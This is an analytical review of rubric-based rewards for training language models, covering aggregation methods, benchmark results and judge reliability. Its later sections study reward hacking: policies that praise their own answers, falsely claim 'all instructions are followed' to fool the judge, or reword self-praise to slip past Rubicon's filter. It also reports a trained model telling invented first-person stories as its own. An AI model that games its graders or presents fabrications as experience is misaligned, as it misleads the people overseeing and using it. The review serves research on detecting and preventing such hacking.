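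Saturation and shaping can work against each other, since saturation reduces differences at the top of a scale and shaping enlarges them. It would be natural to apply saturation to the individual dimensions and shaping to the total, but Huang and colleagues don't specify where they apply each function.

### Replacing the weighted sum

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the method that Yazdani and colleagues propose, treats a rubric like an exam. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. RRT assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality, z, and gives the probability that it meets criterion j as:

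P(met) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A network predicts both values from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts and a prior centred on zero.

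Two answers with equal points can therefore get different rewards. Even a criterion that every answer meets can change the gaps between their rewards, which cannot happen with a weighted sum.

This calculation does not use the rubric's assigned weights. If Φ were a logistic curve and every criterion had the same discrimination, the ranking would depend only on how many criteria an answer meets. Condolence note D, which meets three criteria, would then rank above C, which meets two, even though D misses the criterion with the highest weight. Yazdani and colleagues intend RRT for rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality. A medical rubric with one item for a safety requirement and another for tone fits that description poorly.

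RRT's gains varied by model. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of criteria met across four datasets was 1.7 points higher with RRT than with the weighted sum. It was 0.2 points lower with a smaller Qwen model and 0.1 points higher with a Llama model. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain needs to be replicated. RRT may be more useful for reducing the amount of judging. When the judge checked only the half of the criteria that RRT selected as most informative, the average stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging. Each training step on the medical and science datasets also took about a quarter less time than RRT with full judging.

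Alternating optimisation computes a weighted sum within one class of criteria at a time, rather than across the whole rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training uses the reward from a single class, and the next stage switches to another. On HealthBench, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher with this method than with a reward combining all the classes, averaged over five runs. The order of the classes affected the results, so the paper also introduces a search for a good order.

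Lan and colleagues attribute the gain partly to variance. Averaging several classes smooths out the differences between them, and the combined reward had a measured within-group variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16–0.20 for single classes. This explanation is incomplete because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. Lower variance would do harm if scoring noise made up more of what remained, but *Rubric-Grounded RL* notes that averaging over criteria also reduces independent noise. Lan and colleagues also suggest that when training concentrates on accuracy, the policy can't make up for errors by being more complete, an explanation that avoids this problem.

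*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for answering questions about images, calculates a separate advantage for each criterion within a single update by standardising that criterion's scores across the group. Where the judge can identify the sentence behind a verdict, the advantage applies only to the text up to that sentence, which distinguishes a fault late in an answer from one near the start. A criterion on which all the answers score the same still contributes nothing.

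## What training on rubric anchors improves

Researchers report that training on rubric rewards clearly improved models' answers on open-ended tasks in most published runs. Gains on other tasks are smaller, and some abilities decline.

### Rubicon's training run

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They used just over 5,000 samples in total, drawn from a proprietary collection of more than 900,000 items that included forum questions, exam papers and ordinary conversations. Before training and again between stages, they applied the filter that keeps only prompts with mid-range scores.

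Training had two stages. The first focused on following instructions and making the model a good critic, with code-based checks and static rubrics as the reward. The second focused on creative, emotional and social tasks, with rubrics that relied on high-quality reference answers and on criteria that stronger AI systems wrote for individual prompts.

The team compared the result with the starting model and with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters:

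| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting model | Rubicon | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | fiction | 77.82 | 81.89 | 80.10 |
| WritingBench | many kinds of writing | 75.65 | 80.11 | 74.08 |
| Judgemark v2 | grading creative writing | 56.20 | 69.20 | 61.30 |
| EQ-Bench3 | emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 | 75.60 |
| IFEval | explicit instructions | 83.55 | 81.70 | 81.89 |
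| Collie | writing under constraints | 35.77 | 40.27 | 42.69 |
| IFScale | many instructions at once | 54.68 | 60.79 | 60.92 |
| Average | | 65.29 | 70.50 | 68.08 |

Rubicon's average score rose by 5.21 points, and a large part of that gain comes from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points, and Rubicon's lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.5. Rubicon beats the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on writing and emotional intelligence but trails it on all three tests of instruction following. On IFEval, where short programs check the answers, Rubicon also scores 1.85 points below its starting model.

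The rubrics did not target mathematics, science or programming, so any change there is a side effect. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 77.50 to 81.67, which is only slightly more than one extra problem solved per attempt. AIME 2025 rose by 0.83 points and MATH-500 fell by 0.20. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 63.00 to 60.35, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 63.77 to 59.43. The average of the five scores fell from 73.80 to 73.37.

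Huang and colleagues highlight the gains on AIME and conclude that the model kept its general abilities, but they do not discuss the two larger losses. They give no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise. But the drop on LiveCodeBench is slightly larger than the gain on AIME 2024, so if the gain counts as an improvement in mathematics, the drop should count as a loss in programming.

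Scores rose on all six tests of general knowledge and reading. Five rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and the sixth, an emotional-intelligence quiz called IQuiz-EQ, rose from 68.75 to 75.00.

### The seesaw between creativity and instructions

Huang and colleagues split the training into stages because mixing different types of task often lowered overall performance. They call this conflict the "seesaw effect" and illustrate it with two more models, each trained on one type of rubric alone:

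- With only creativity and empathy rubrics, the model lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval.
- With only instruction-following rubrics, it lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3.

These losses are unsurprising because a creativity rubric gives no points for keeping to a word limit. The two-stage model did much better than each specialist in the area where that specialist was weak. It gained 4.50 points on Collie and 6.20 on EQ-Bench3, and it lost less than a third as much on IFEval as the creative model did.

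Huang and colleagues report that training a model on both types of rubric at once went badly, but they give no scores for those runs. Without this important control, the benefit of two stages over a single mixed run remains unmeasured. They describe the two-stage schedule as a pragmatic measure, not a definitive solution.

A later run on the same starting model suggests that mixed training can work. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 13,000 prompts covering instruction following, writing and decision support. GPT-5 wrote a fixed rubric for each prompt before training. The reward is a weighted average of the rubric score and an overall grade, and the overall grade counts for less as training goes on. If a prompt sets explicit limits, such as a length or a required phrase, code checks them and the result is included in the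 average.

IFEval rose from 85.4 to 87.5 and Creative Writing v3 from 77.3 to 82.6, so neither ability improved at the expense of the other. The code checks may explain why both improved, because a story that ignores a length limit loses reward even if it does well on every other criterion. Because these checks also contributed to the reward, the gains can't be attributed entirely to the rubrics.

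### Did the style change as intended?

Huang and colleagues also claim that rubrics can steer a model's style, and they support this mainly with sample answers. The answer about an Alpine trek, their example of the "Plain Narrative" style, meets the rubric's call for physical detail but breaks several of its other criteria:

| What the rubric asks for | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| Understated emotion | A "primal thrill" and a racing pulse |
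| Value in ordinary life | A near-fall on a ridge, after which the mountain "responded" |
| Insight without lecturing | A closing lesson about the untamed spirit in everyone |
| Short, plain sentences | Long sentences with several similes |

The starting model answered the same question by explaining that it has no emotions or personal moments, suggesting a few experiences that make people feel alive, and asking for the user's own story. Training replaced this standard chatbot disclaimer with a vivid first-person story. This supports the claim that a rubric can change a model's voice, but the new voice isn't the plain one that the rubric describes.

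The story is also untrue, since a language model has never climbed a mountain. None of the rubric's criteria concerns truth, and any hint of artificiality counts as a significant failure, so a model would probably lose points for acknowledging that it is a language model.

A second sample, in Chinese, comes closer to the intended style. Asked whether its parents had spoiled it, the model describes a father who worked in a textile mill, carried his child to school on his back, and later gave the child a pair of socks knitted from an old jumper. In its reasoning before the answer, the model writes that it is an AI without real experiences and can invent a realistic story. It doesn't say in the answer that the story is invented.

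The main Rubicon model, which did not specialise in this style, kept some of its predecessor's habits. Huang and colleagues gave both models a prompt about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Both named the keeper Elias, put a serpent on the wax seal, and included a warning that the light is not what it seems. A few selected samples cannot show how often the trained model writes in the intended style. That would require a blind comparison over many prompts, which the paper doesn't report.

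### Separate criteria compared with a single score

The Rubicon team reports no version trained on overall grades, so its results do not show whether separate written criteria were necessary. Gunjal and colleagues made that comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varying the information given to the judge, gpt-4o-mini. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both from reference answers.

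The best version, which used implicit aggregation, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than the Direct-Likert baseline, which uses no rubric. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 42.8%. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so a policy can't raise its score there by learning what a judge scores highly.

A separate experiment shows where the improvement comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

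| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written from reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points. Giving it a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points when the rubric was written without a reference answer, and by 12.0 when it was written from one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference, but the gap is only 0.3 points. The 4.2-point advantage of rubrics written from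 a reference answer is more convincing.

One version used a generic rubric, with the same four criteria for every prompt: the answer had to be correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did worse than the versions with prompt-specific rubrics, and the same explanation fits. For the question about sodium bicarbonate, gpt-4o-mini has to work out the correct dose under the generic rubric, whereas the prompt-specific rubric states it.

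Other details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect:

- Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric.
- Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and the score stayed at 37.2%.
- Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for a model to write because it must anticipate the policy's mistakes. Small differences in these experiments are hard to interpret, because training on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers gave a score of 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, with apparently the same training prompts. The 1.1-point advantage of synthetic rubrics over human ones is smaller than this 1.3-point gap, so it is weak evidence that models write better rubrics than physicians.

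How much the rubrics helped depended on the training judge. With gpt-4o-mini, policies scored 27.9% with rubrics and 25.3% with overall grades. The scores were 26.7% and 22.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and 25.0% and 24.9% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The gain with the smaller Qwen judge supports the view that explicit criteria help weak judges most, but the benefit does not decline steadily as judges get larger.

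### Checklists for following instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison for instruction following in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). To write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, they collected answers of varying quality, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct list the ways an answer could fail.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model gave each answer 25 scores on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged these to reduce noise. Where code could check an item exactly, they included its result in the average. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike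 GRPO, DPO here used a fixed set of answers, so the judge scored no new answers as the policy changed.

Viswanathan and colleagues repeated this procedure with other ways of choosing the better answer, including ArmoRM, a widely used reward model:

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval average | InFoBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
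| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same judge, with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The two versions with the same judge make the fairest comparison, because they differ mainly in whether the judge had a checklist. Training without the checklist made the model worse on both benchmarks, while training with it improved the model on these two and on the three others in the study.

The title's claim about reward models needs some qualification, because checklists stand out more for the consistency of their gains than for their size. On InFoBench, checklists beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points. Another reward model, Skywork, did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, but lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench.

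In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To correct this, the researchers added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist. It requires a direct reply in a suitable tone, without off-topic material.

### Results from 2026

Newer studies have repeated the basic finding with other models. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares several automatic methods of writing rubrics by using each to train three policies with GRPO. Every method improved all three policies on both benchmarks, so developers do not seem to need a particular rubric generator to get some benefit.

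One of the stronger recent results comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,460 science questions and compared ordinary rubric rewards with their own method, Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL). Before training, RSRL sorts the criteria into six broad abilities, such as explaining causes or assessing evidence. Training on each question then works as follows:

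1. The policy writes four trial answers, which show the ability it is weakest in.
2. If the policy rarely succeeds at that ability, half of its eight training answers come from sampling that favours it. Otherwise, the policy writes all eight without help.
3. The update gives extra credit to answers that do better on the weak ability, and it corrects for the change in sampling.

The criteria stay fixed throughout. The policy learns to answer the original question, without the help it had during sampling.

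| Benchmark | Starting model | Ordinary rubric rewards | RSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 64.49 | 69.37 | 71.92 |
| SQAv2 | 81.44 | 84.02 | 85.84 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.80 | 45.20 | 47.60 |
| RubricHub science questions | 50.82 | 54.93 | 55.01 |

Ordinary rubric rewards improved all four scores, and RSRL improved them further. The design is stronger than those of the earlier studies because the training judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not grade the final answers. Gemma-4-31B-it, a model from a different developer, graded the open-ended benchmarks, and GPQA-Diamond has an answer key.

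The extra benefit of RSRL is less certain than the benefit of rubric rewards in general. RSRL beat ordinary rubric rewards by only 0.08 points on unseen questions from RubricHub, the source of the training data. On GPQA-Diamond, it led by 2.4 points, or about five of 198 questions. RSRL also generated 12,800 trial answers beyond the 25,600 used for updates. In a test on 128 questions, removing either the guided sampling or the extra credit cut the overall score from 55.4 to about 48.4, well below the 54.3 of ordinary rubric rewards. The two parts may work only together, but such a large drop could also mean that results vary considerably between runs.

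Training the same model to imitate 606 good answers gave 69.37 on ResearchQA, the same score as ordinary rubric rewards. It did worse on the other three benchmarks and brought no improvement on RubricHub.

A much smaller run produced a positive but uncertain result. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on expert criteria for instruction following. They kept 81 of their 402 prompts for validation and spent about $12 on judging by Gemini 3 Flash. The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so the improvement did not come from padding.

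Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure its gain. They acknowledge that this tends to exaggerate the improvement. They then generated new answers and had a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, grade them. The gain fell from 0.039 to 0.023, which was too small to distinguish from chance with so few prompts. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, the test can't show how much of the original gain depended on how Gemini grades.

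### Who scored the answers

In many of these studies, the final test resembles the training reward. Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini to judge their policies' responses both during training and on HealthBench. Any bias in that judge affects both the reward and the test score, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from the policies fitting that bias.

Using a different judge reduces this problem, but a policy can still learn to raise its score by mentioning as many likely points as possible. HealthBench, InFoBench and ResearchQA all grade an answer against a list of requirements, much like the rubrics used in training, and this strategy would raise scores on almost any such list. A reader might prefer a shorter answer with better priorities, but a second judge with the same list wouldn't detect the difference.

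Benchmarks with programs or answer keys avoid both problems. The table compares changes from the starting model, in points, on one benchmark of each type:

| Training run | Graded by a judge model | Checked by a program or answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Rubicon | Creative Writing v3: +4.1 | IFEval: −1.9 |
| Weng and colleagues | Creative Writing v3: +5.3 | IFEval: +2.1 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | InFoBench: +6.0 | IFEval: +1.3 |
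| RSRL | ResearchQA: +7.4 | GPQA-Diamond: +4.8 |

In each run, the gain is larger on the judge's scores than on the exact checks. Training on open-ended answers should improve open-ended answers most, so this difference doesn't prove that the judges are too generous. Three of the four runs also improved on the exact checks, which suggests that training with rubric rewards can teach skills that don't depend on a judge's preferences.

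Exact checks can't measure empathy or good prose, so the best evidence for those would be blind ratings by people, which are scarce. *RARE* reports that both people and models preferred the output of its trained policy, but it revised its rubrics during training, so it doesn't test fixed criteria. Huang and colleagues collected human ratings of Rubicon's answers at scale and found that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect them, but their paper does not include the ratings.

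## The case that anchors prevent reward hacking

Some developers adopt rubrics partly because they expect written criteria to be harder to exploit than other rewards. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes preference reward models as hard to interpret and prone to reward hacking, and proposes rubrics as an alternative. Mahmoud and colleagues found a good deal of hacking under rubrics in their experiments, but they agree that criteria are easier to interpret and control than an overall rating.

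### What written criteria add

A judge that returns one overall grade has wide discretion. It might give 8 out of 10 to a warm, detailed reply about a parent's chest pain that never mentions an ambulance. A judge that must check whether the reply says to call an ambulance has much less discretion, because the instruction is either there or not. This fits an experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, in which training with the same judge improved instruction following only when the judge had a checklist.

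Separate criteria also limit the effect of a single mistake. With the normalised weighted sum, a wrong verdict changes the reward by only that criterion's share of the total weight. In the condolence rubric, whose weights add up to 8, wrongly accepting a note's length adds 1/8 to its reward. Bias in an overall grade has no such limit. But this protection depends on the errors being independent. If a confident tone sways the judge on all four criteria, the combined error can be as large as with an overall grade.

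Developers can also audit the reward item by item. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives this as an advantage of reward models that write out their criteria before scoring. Mahmoud and colleagues used item-by-item records to collect 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that every member of their reference panel rejected, and sorted them by cause. But people can read only a sample of the verdicts, because a single pass through Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, at about 120 verdicts per prompt, produces about 2.4 million.

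When an audit reveals a loophole, a developer can add or reword a criterion and continue training, without collecting the new comparisons that a preference reward model would need.

### The argument in four premises

These advantages explain why rubrics might reduce reward hacking. The claim that they prevent it is stronger and needs four premises:

1. Judging: the judge applies every criterion correctly.
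2. Coverage: the criteria include everything that matters.
3. Aggregation: the formula that combines the verdicts keeps important things important.
4. Durability: judging, coverage and aggregation all stay sound as the policy changes.

Let q_j(y) be 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Let c_j(y) be the judge's verdict and Q(y) the true quality of the answer. Correct judging means c_j(y) = q_j(y). Full coverage means Q(y) depends only on q_1(y), …, q_K(y), and sound aggregation means the reward ranks those combinations in the same order as Q. If all three conditions hold for every answer the policy learns to write, a worse answer never earns more than a better one, so training has no shortcut to reinforce.

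If any one premise fails, a shortcut can appear even though the others hold. The reply about chest pain shows how:

- Judging fails if the judge accepts "keep an eye on him and get help if it gets worse" as urging emergency care. The policy can then earn the credit with vague advice.
- Coverage fails if the rubric has no item on false statements. A reply can meet every criterion and also recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, at no cost to its reward.
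- Aggregation fails if calling an ambulance has a weight of 5 and ten minor items have a weight of 1 each. A reply that covers all the minor items but omits the ambulance gets 10/15, while a reply with the ambulance and four minor items gets 9/15.
- Durability fails if the rubric rewards naming the warning signs and the policy learns to list forty symptoms in every reply. The list still meets the criterion, but it buries the advice. Nobody wrote an item against such lists because no early reply contained one.

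Real judges and rubrics never satisfy the premises exactly, but they don't need to. Their errors lead to hacking only if they consistently favour a particular kind of answer and the policy produces that kind of answer often enough during training to learn from it.

A gap therefore makes hacking possible but not certain. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this with CHERRL, an environment for building known biases into the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, each with a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six settings but not in the other two, where the researchers suspect the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to discover in time.

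Gunjal and colleagues include similar conditions in their advice on writing rubrics. They want each item to make sense on its own, so that a judge can assess it without outside knowledge. They also ask for comprehensive coverage, weights that put factual correctness above style, and criteria that reflect expert knowledge. None of this advice concerns durability, though Shan and Shao come closer to that topic when they describe reward hacking as overfitting to a single, brittle estimate of what the criteria should be. Mahmoud and colleagues also warn that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it.

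### Rubicon's defence rubric

Rubicon's defence rubric is the most direct attempt to make anchors prevent reward hacking in practice. Huang and colleagues based it on tricks that recurred in high-scoring answers from early runs, when training covered only a few abilities. It filters out two of these tricks, praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. Chen and colleagues call criteria that developers derive from past failures "error-inductive" rubrics.

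Self-praise is an easy way for a model to try to raise its score. A line such as "this response is comprehensive and well structured" adds nothing for the reader, but it may lead a judge to mark the criteria for completeness and structure as met.

The filter is a prompt for a language model. The model receives the answer alone, without the user's question or the task's rubric, and works through these steps:

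1. Read the whole text and separate the main answer from any added commentary.
2. Isolate the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
3. Check whether that sentence praises the user's question. It must both refer to the question and contain praise, such as "great", "interesting" or "worth exploring".
4. Scan the full text for praise of the answer itself, in any of three forms: a phrase such as "this response is" followed by praise, a favourable comment that starts with "Note:" or an asterisk, or a favourable comment marked with bold type.

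The model then reports whether it found each kind of praise and quotes the matching text. If it found either kind, the veto sets the answer's reward to zero.

In the prompt's own examples, an answer that opens with "This is a great question." fails the check because it praises the question. The opening "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field." is allowed because "interesting", though one of the listed words of praise, describes the field and not the question. If the rest of the answer contains no self-praise either, the judge scores it as usual.

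These rules are much closer to an anchor in the strict sense than Rubicon's rubric for creativity is, because they specify what the judge must find in the text. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as deterministic, but the fixed rules are applied by a language model, which can misread a sentence.

### Evidence that the filter worked

Huang and colleagues report that the filter made training more stable, allowed longer and more productive runs, and reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made it pointless to continue earlier runs. They do not quantify any of these effects. The paper contains no reward curves, no count of flagged answers, and no pair of runs that differ only in the filter. Its only ablation concerns the mix of creative and instruction-following rubrics.

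The claim is harder to assess because the filter entered training along with later stages that had different tasks and rubrics, and any of these changes could have made training more stable. The reduction in reward spikes is also weak evidence of better answers, because the filter sets the reward for flagged answers to zero and so removes their high scores by definition. To show that quality improved, the team would need a reference judge or human readers to compare answers from runs with and without the filter. Huang and colleagues list the precise mechanisms of reward hacking as an open question.

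There is better evidence that self-praise is worth blocking. In the CHERRL experiments, the researchers trained one policy with an ordinary judge and another with a bonus for self-praise, then tested both:

| Training | Instruction-following benchmark | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

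Each column reports separate training runs on data for that kind of task. In both cases, the policy that learned to praise itself ended up worse than the model it started from. The researchers added the bonus deliberately, so the results show how much harm such a bias can do but not how strongly an ordinary judge favours self-praise.

### Similar rules in RIFL and Kimi K2

Two other developers wrote rules against the same behaviour. He et al., most of them at Meta, trained Llama 4 Maverick with a method called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). In early experiments, the policy inserted claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving high rewards. In response, the team added two criteria to the rubric for every prompt. The first is that the response has no odd artefacts, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the second is that it is complete,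 with no cut-off final sentence.

RIFL gives a reward of 1 to an answer that meets every criterion and 0 to any other answer, so failing either new criterion removes the whole reward, much as Rubicon's veto does. But RIFL deters self-praise less when an answer already breaks one of the user's instructions. That answer's reward is already 0, so adding self-praise can't lower it. In Rubicon, the same answer might have earned partial credit, which the veto would remove.

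He and colleagues write that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They also trained a policy without the criteria, but they describe the difference only in words and illustrate it with one prompt. In that prompt, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the criteria follows most of the jokes with a bracketed note explaining how they meet the requirements, then revises one joke and reprints the whole set more than once. The policy trained with the criteria writes five jokes and stops.

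The criteria removed the self-assessment, and the second answer is clearly easier to use, but all five of its jokes involve fruit or vegetables when the request was for about half. The full RIFL method raised the policy's score on the team's own benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1. He and colleagues give no score for the method without the criteria, so how much the criteria contributed to this gain is unknown.

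RIFL also tries to correct the judge by training it on verdicts by human experts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. He and colleagues report that the untrained judge was easier to exploit. In their example, a user wants an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation marks. The policy that learned from the untrained judge rewrites the invitation several times and comments on its punctuation. The policy that learned from the trained judge leaves out the commentary, but its invitation has about twice the permitted number of exclamation marks.

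It isn't clear whether the run with the weaker judge included the two extra criteria. If it did, they failed to stop the behaviour they were meant to prevent. That would be unsurprising, because a judge that accepts false claims of compliance may also wrongly accept that an answer is free of artefacts.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used comparable rules to train its open model Kimi K2 in 2025. For open-ended tasks, a copy of the model acts as a critic and ranks answers by comparing them in pairs against several sets of criteria. One set is meant specifically to prevent reward hacking. Its two rules forbid answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good or how they fulfil the request. Answers may still describe their own content. For tasks with explicit instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim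 to have followed an instruction.

| | Rubicon | RIFL | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules target | Praise of the question in the first sentence, and listed forms of self-praise | Artefacts such as long self-evaluation, and cut-off endings | Opening compliments, and any explanation of why the answer is good |
| What applies them | A language model with a separate prompt | The judge, as part of the rubric | The model itself, as critic |
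| Penalty | Zero reward | Zero reward | Usually a lower rank |
| Published test of the rules | None | One worked example | None |

The penalty in Kimi K2 is less strict because the critic can weigh most criteria against its own general judgment of quality. Moonshot also acknowledges that its rules discourage self-assessment of every kind, including remarks such as "this may not be accurate", so the model may sound more certain than it should. A rule against one way of pleasing the judge can therefore reward a confident tone instead.

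### How a fixed filter can fail

Rubicon's filter is specific enough to test by hand. The table applies the filter's rules literally to four pieces of text. The third is adapted from RIFL's jokes. A language model might read the rules more loosely and get some of these cases right.

| Text in the answer | Result under the rules | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a great question." | Flagged | Flagged |
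| A heading, then "What a great question!" on the next line | Not flagged, because the first sentence ends at the line break | Flagged |
| "(This joke meets the counting to 10 requirement.)" | Not flagged, because it matches none of the three forms of self-praise | Flagged |
| "This article is well argued", when the user has asked for a review of an article | Flagged, because it matches "this article is" followed by praise | Not flagged |

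The third case matters most because Meta's policy learned to write notes of this kind. Read literally, Rubicon's rules would miss them, but Kimi K2's ban on explaining how an answer fulfils the request would cover them. In the fourth case, the filter would wrongly give a useful review zero, because it doesn't receive the user's question and so can't identify the article as the user's.

GRPO can reinforce reworded self-praise even when a filter gives obvious self-praise a score of 0. Suppose that four answers to a prompt are equally good, but the judge gives self-praise higher scores. Two plain answers get 0.6 each, one with obvious self-praise gets 0 from the filter, and one with reworded self-praise gets 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about +0.33, +0.33, −1.67 and +1. The update strongly discourages the obvious version, but it encourages the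 reworded version three times as much as either plain answer, because the filter doesn't remove the judge's bias.

This outcome requires the policy to produce reworded self-praise. Neither Huang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report searching for it in their trained models, so it is unknown whether their policies produced any.

Broader rules are harder to evade. RIFL's criterion on artefacts doesn't depend on particular phrases, so a new form of self-praise could still violate it. But the judge has to decide what counts as an artefact and how much self-evaluation is too much, which brings back some of the discretion that written criteria were meant to remove. Kimi K2's rules are a compromise, since they define the unwanted sentence by its purpose rather than its wording. Their effect on expressions of doubt, however, shows that a broad rule can also suppress useful text.

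A filter based on early runs also misses tricks that the policy discovers later. When the CHERRL researchers trained on instruction-following data, the policy began exploiting a bonus for particular words around step 116 in one run, and a bonus for self-praise around step 478 in another. They link the delay to how rarely self-praise appeared in successful answers early in training, which gave the policy less chance to learn it by accident. A team that stopped both runs at step 300 and examined the highest-scoring answers would have found the favoured words but probably not the self-praise.

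## Does the judge apply the criteria correctly?

Anchors can prevent reward hacking only if the judge credits the criteria that an answer meets and no others. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested this in May 2026 by using different models for reward and evaluation, whereas Gunjal and colleagues had used the same model for both. One judge supplies the reward during training, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grades the same answers against the same rubrics only for evaluation. All the models get the same grading prompt, and the same formula turns their verdicts into a score, so any gap between the two scores comes from the verdicts.

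### How often judges agree with the panel

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of the panel. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy for the main experiments, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and the judges graded its answers. The table gives shares of all verdicts, so the three figures for each subject add up to 100%.

| Judge | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly credits: medicine | Wrongly credits: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science |
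|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every judge in the table wrongly credits criteria more often than it wrongly rejects them, and Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly ever rejects a criterion that the panel accepts. Under GRPO, this leniency is harmful if it causes vague answers to score higher than more precise ones.

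GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement also overstates how reliable its credits are, because most criteria go unmet. The untrained policy satisfied about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejects 6.8%, it credits about 33% in total, and nearly a third of those credits are wrong. By the same rough estimate, about 16% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits are wrong.

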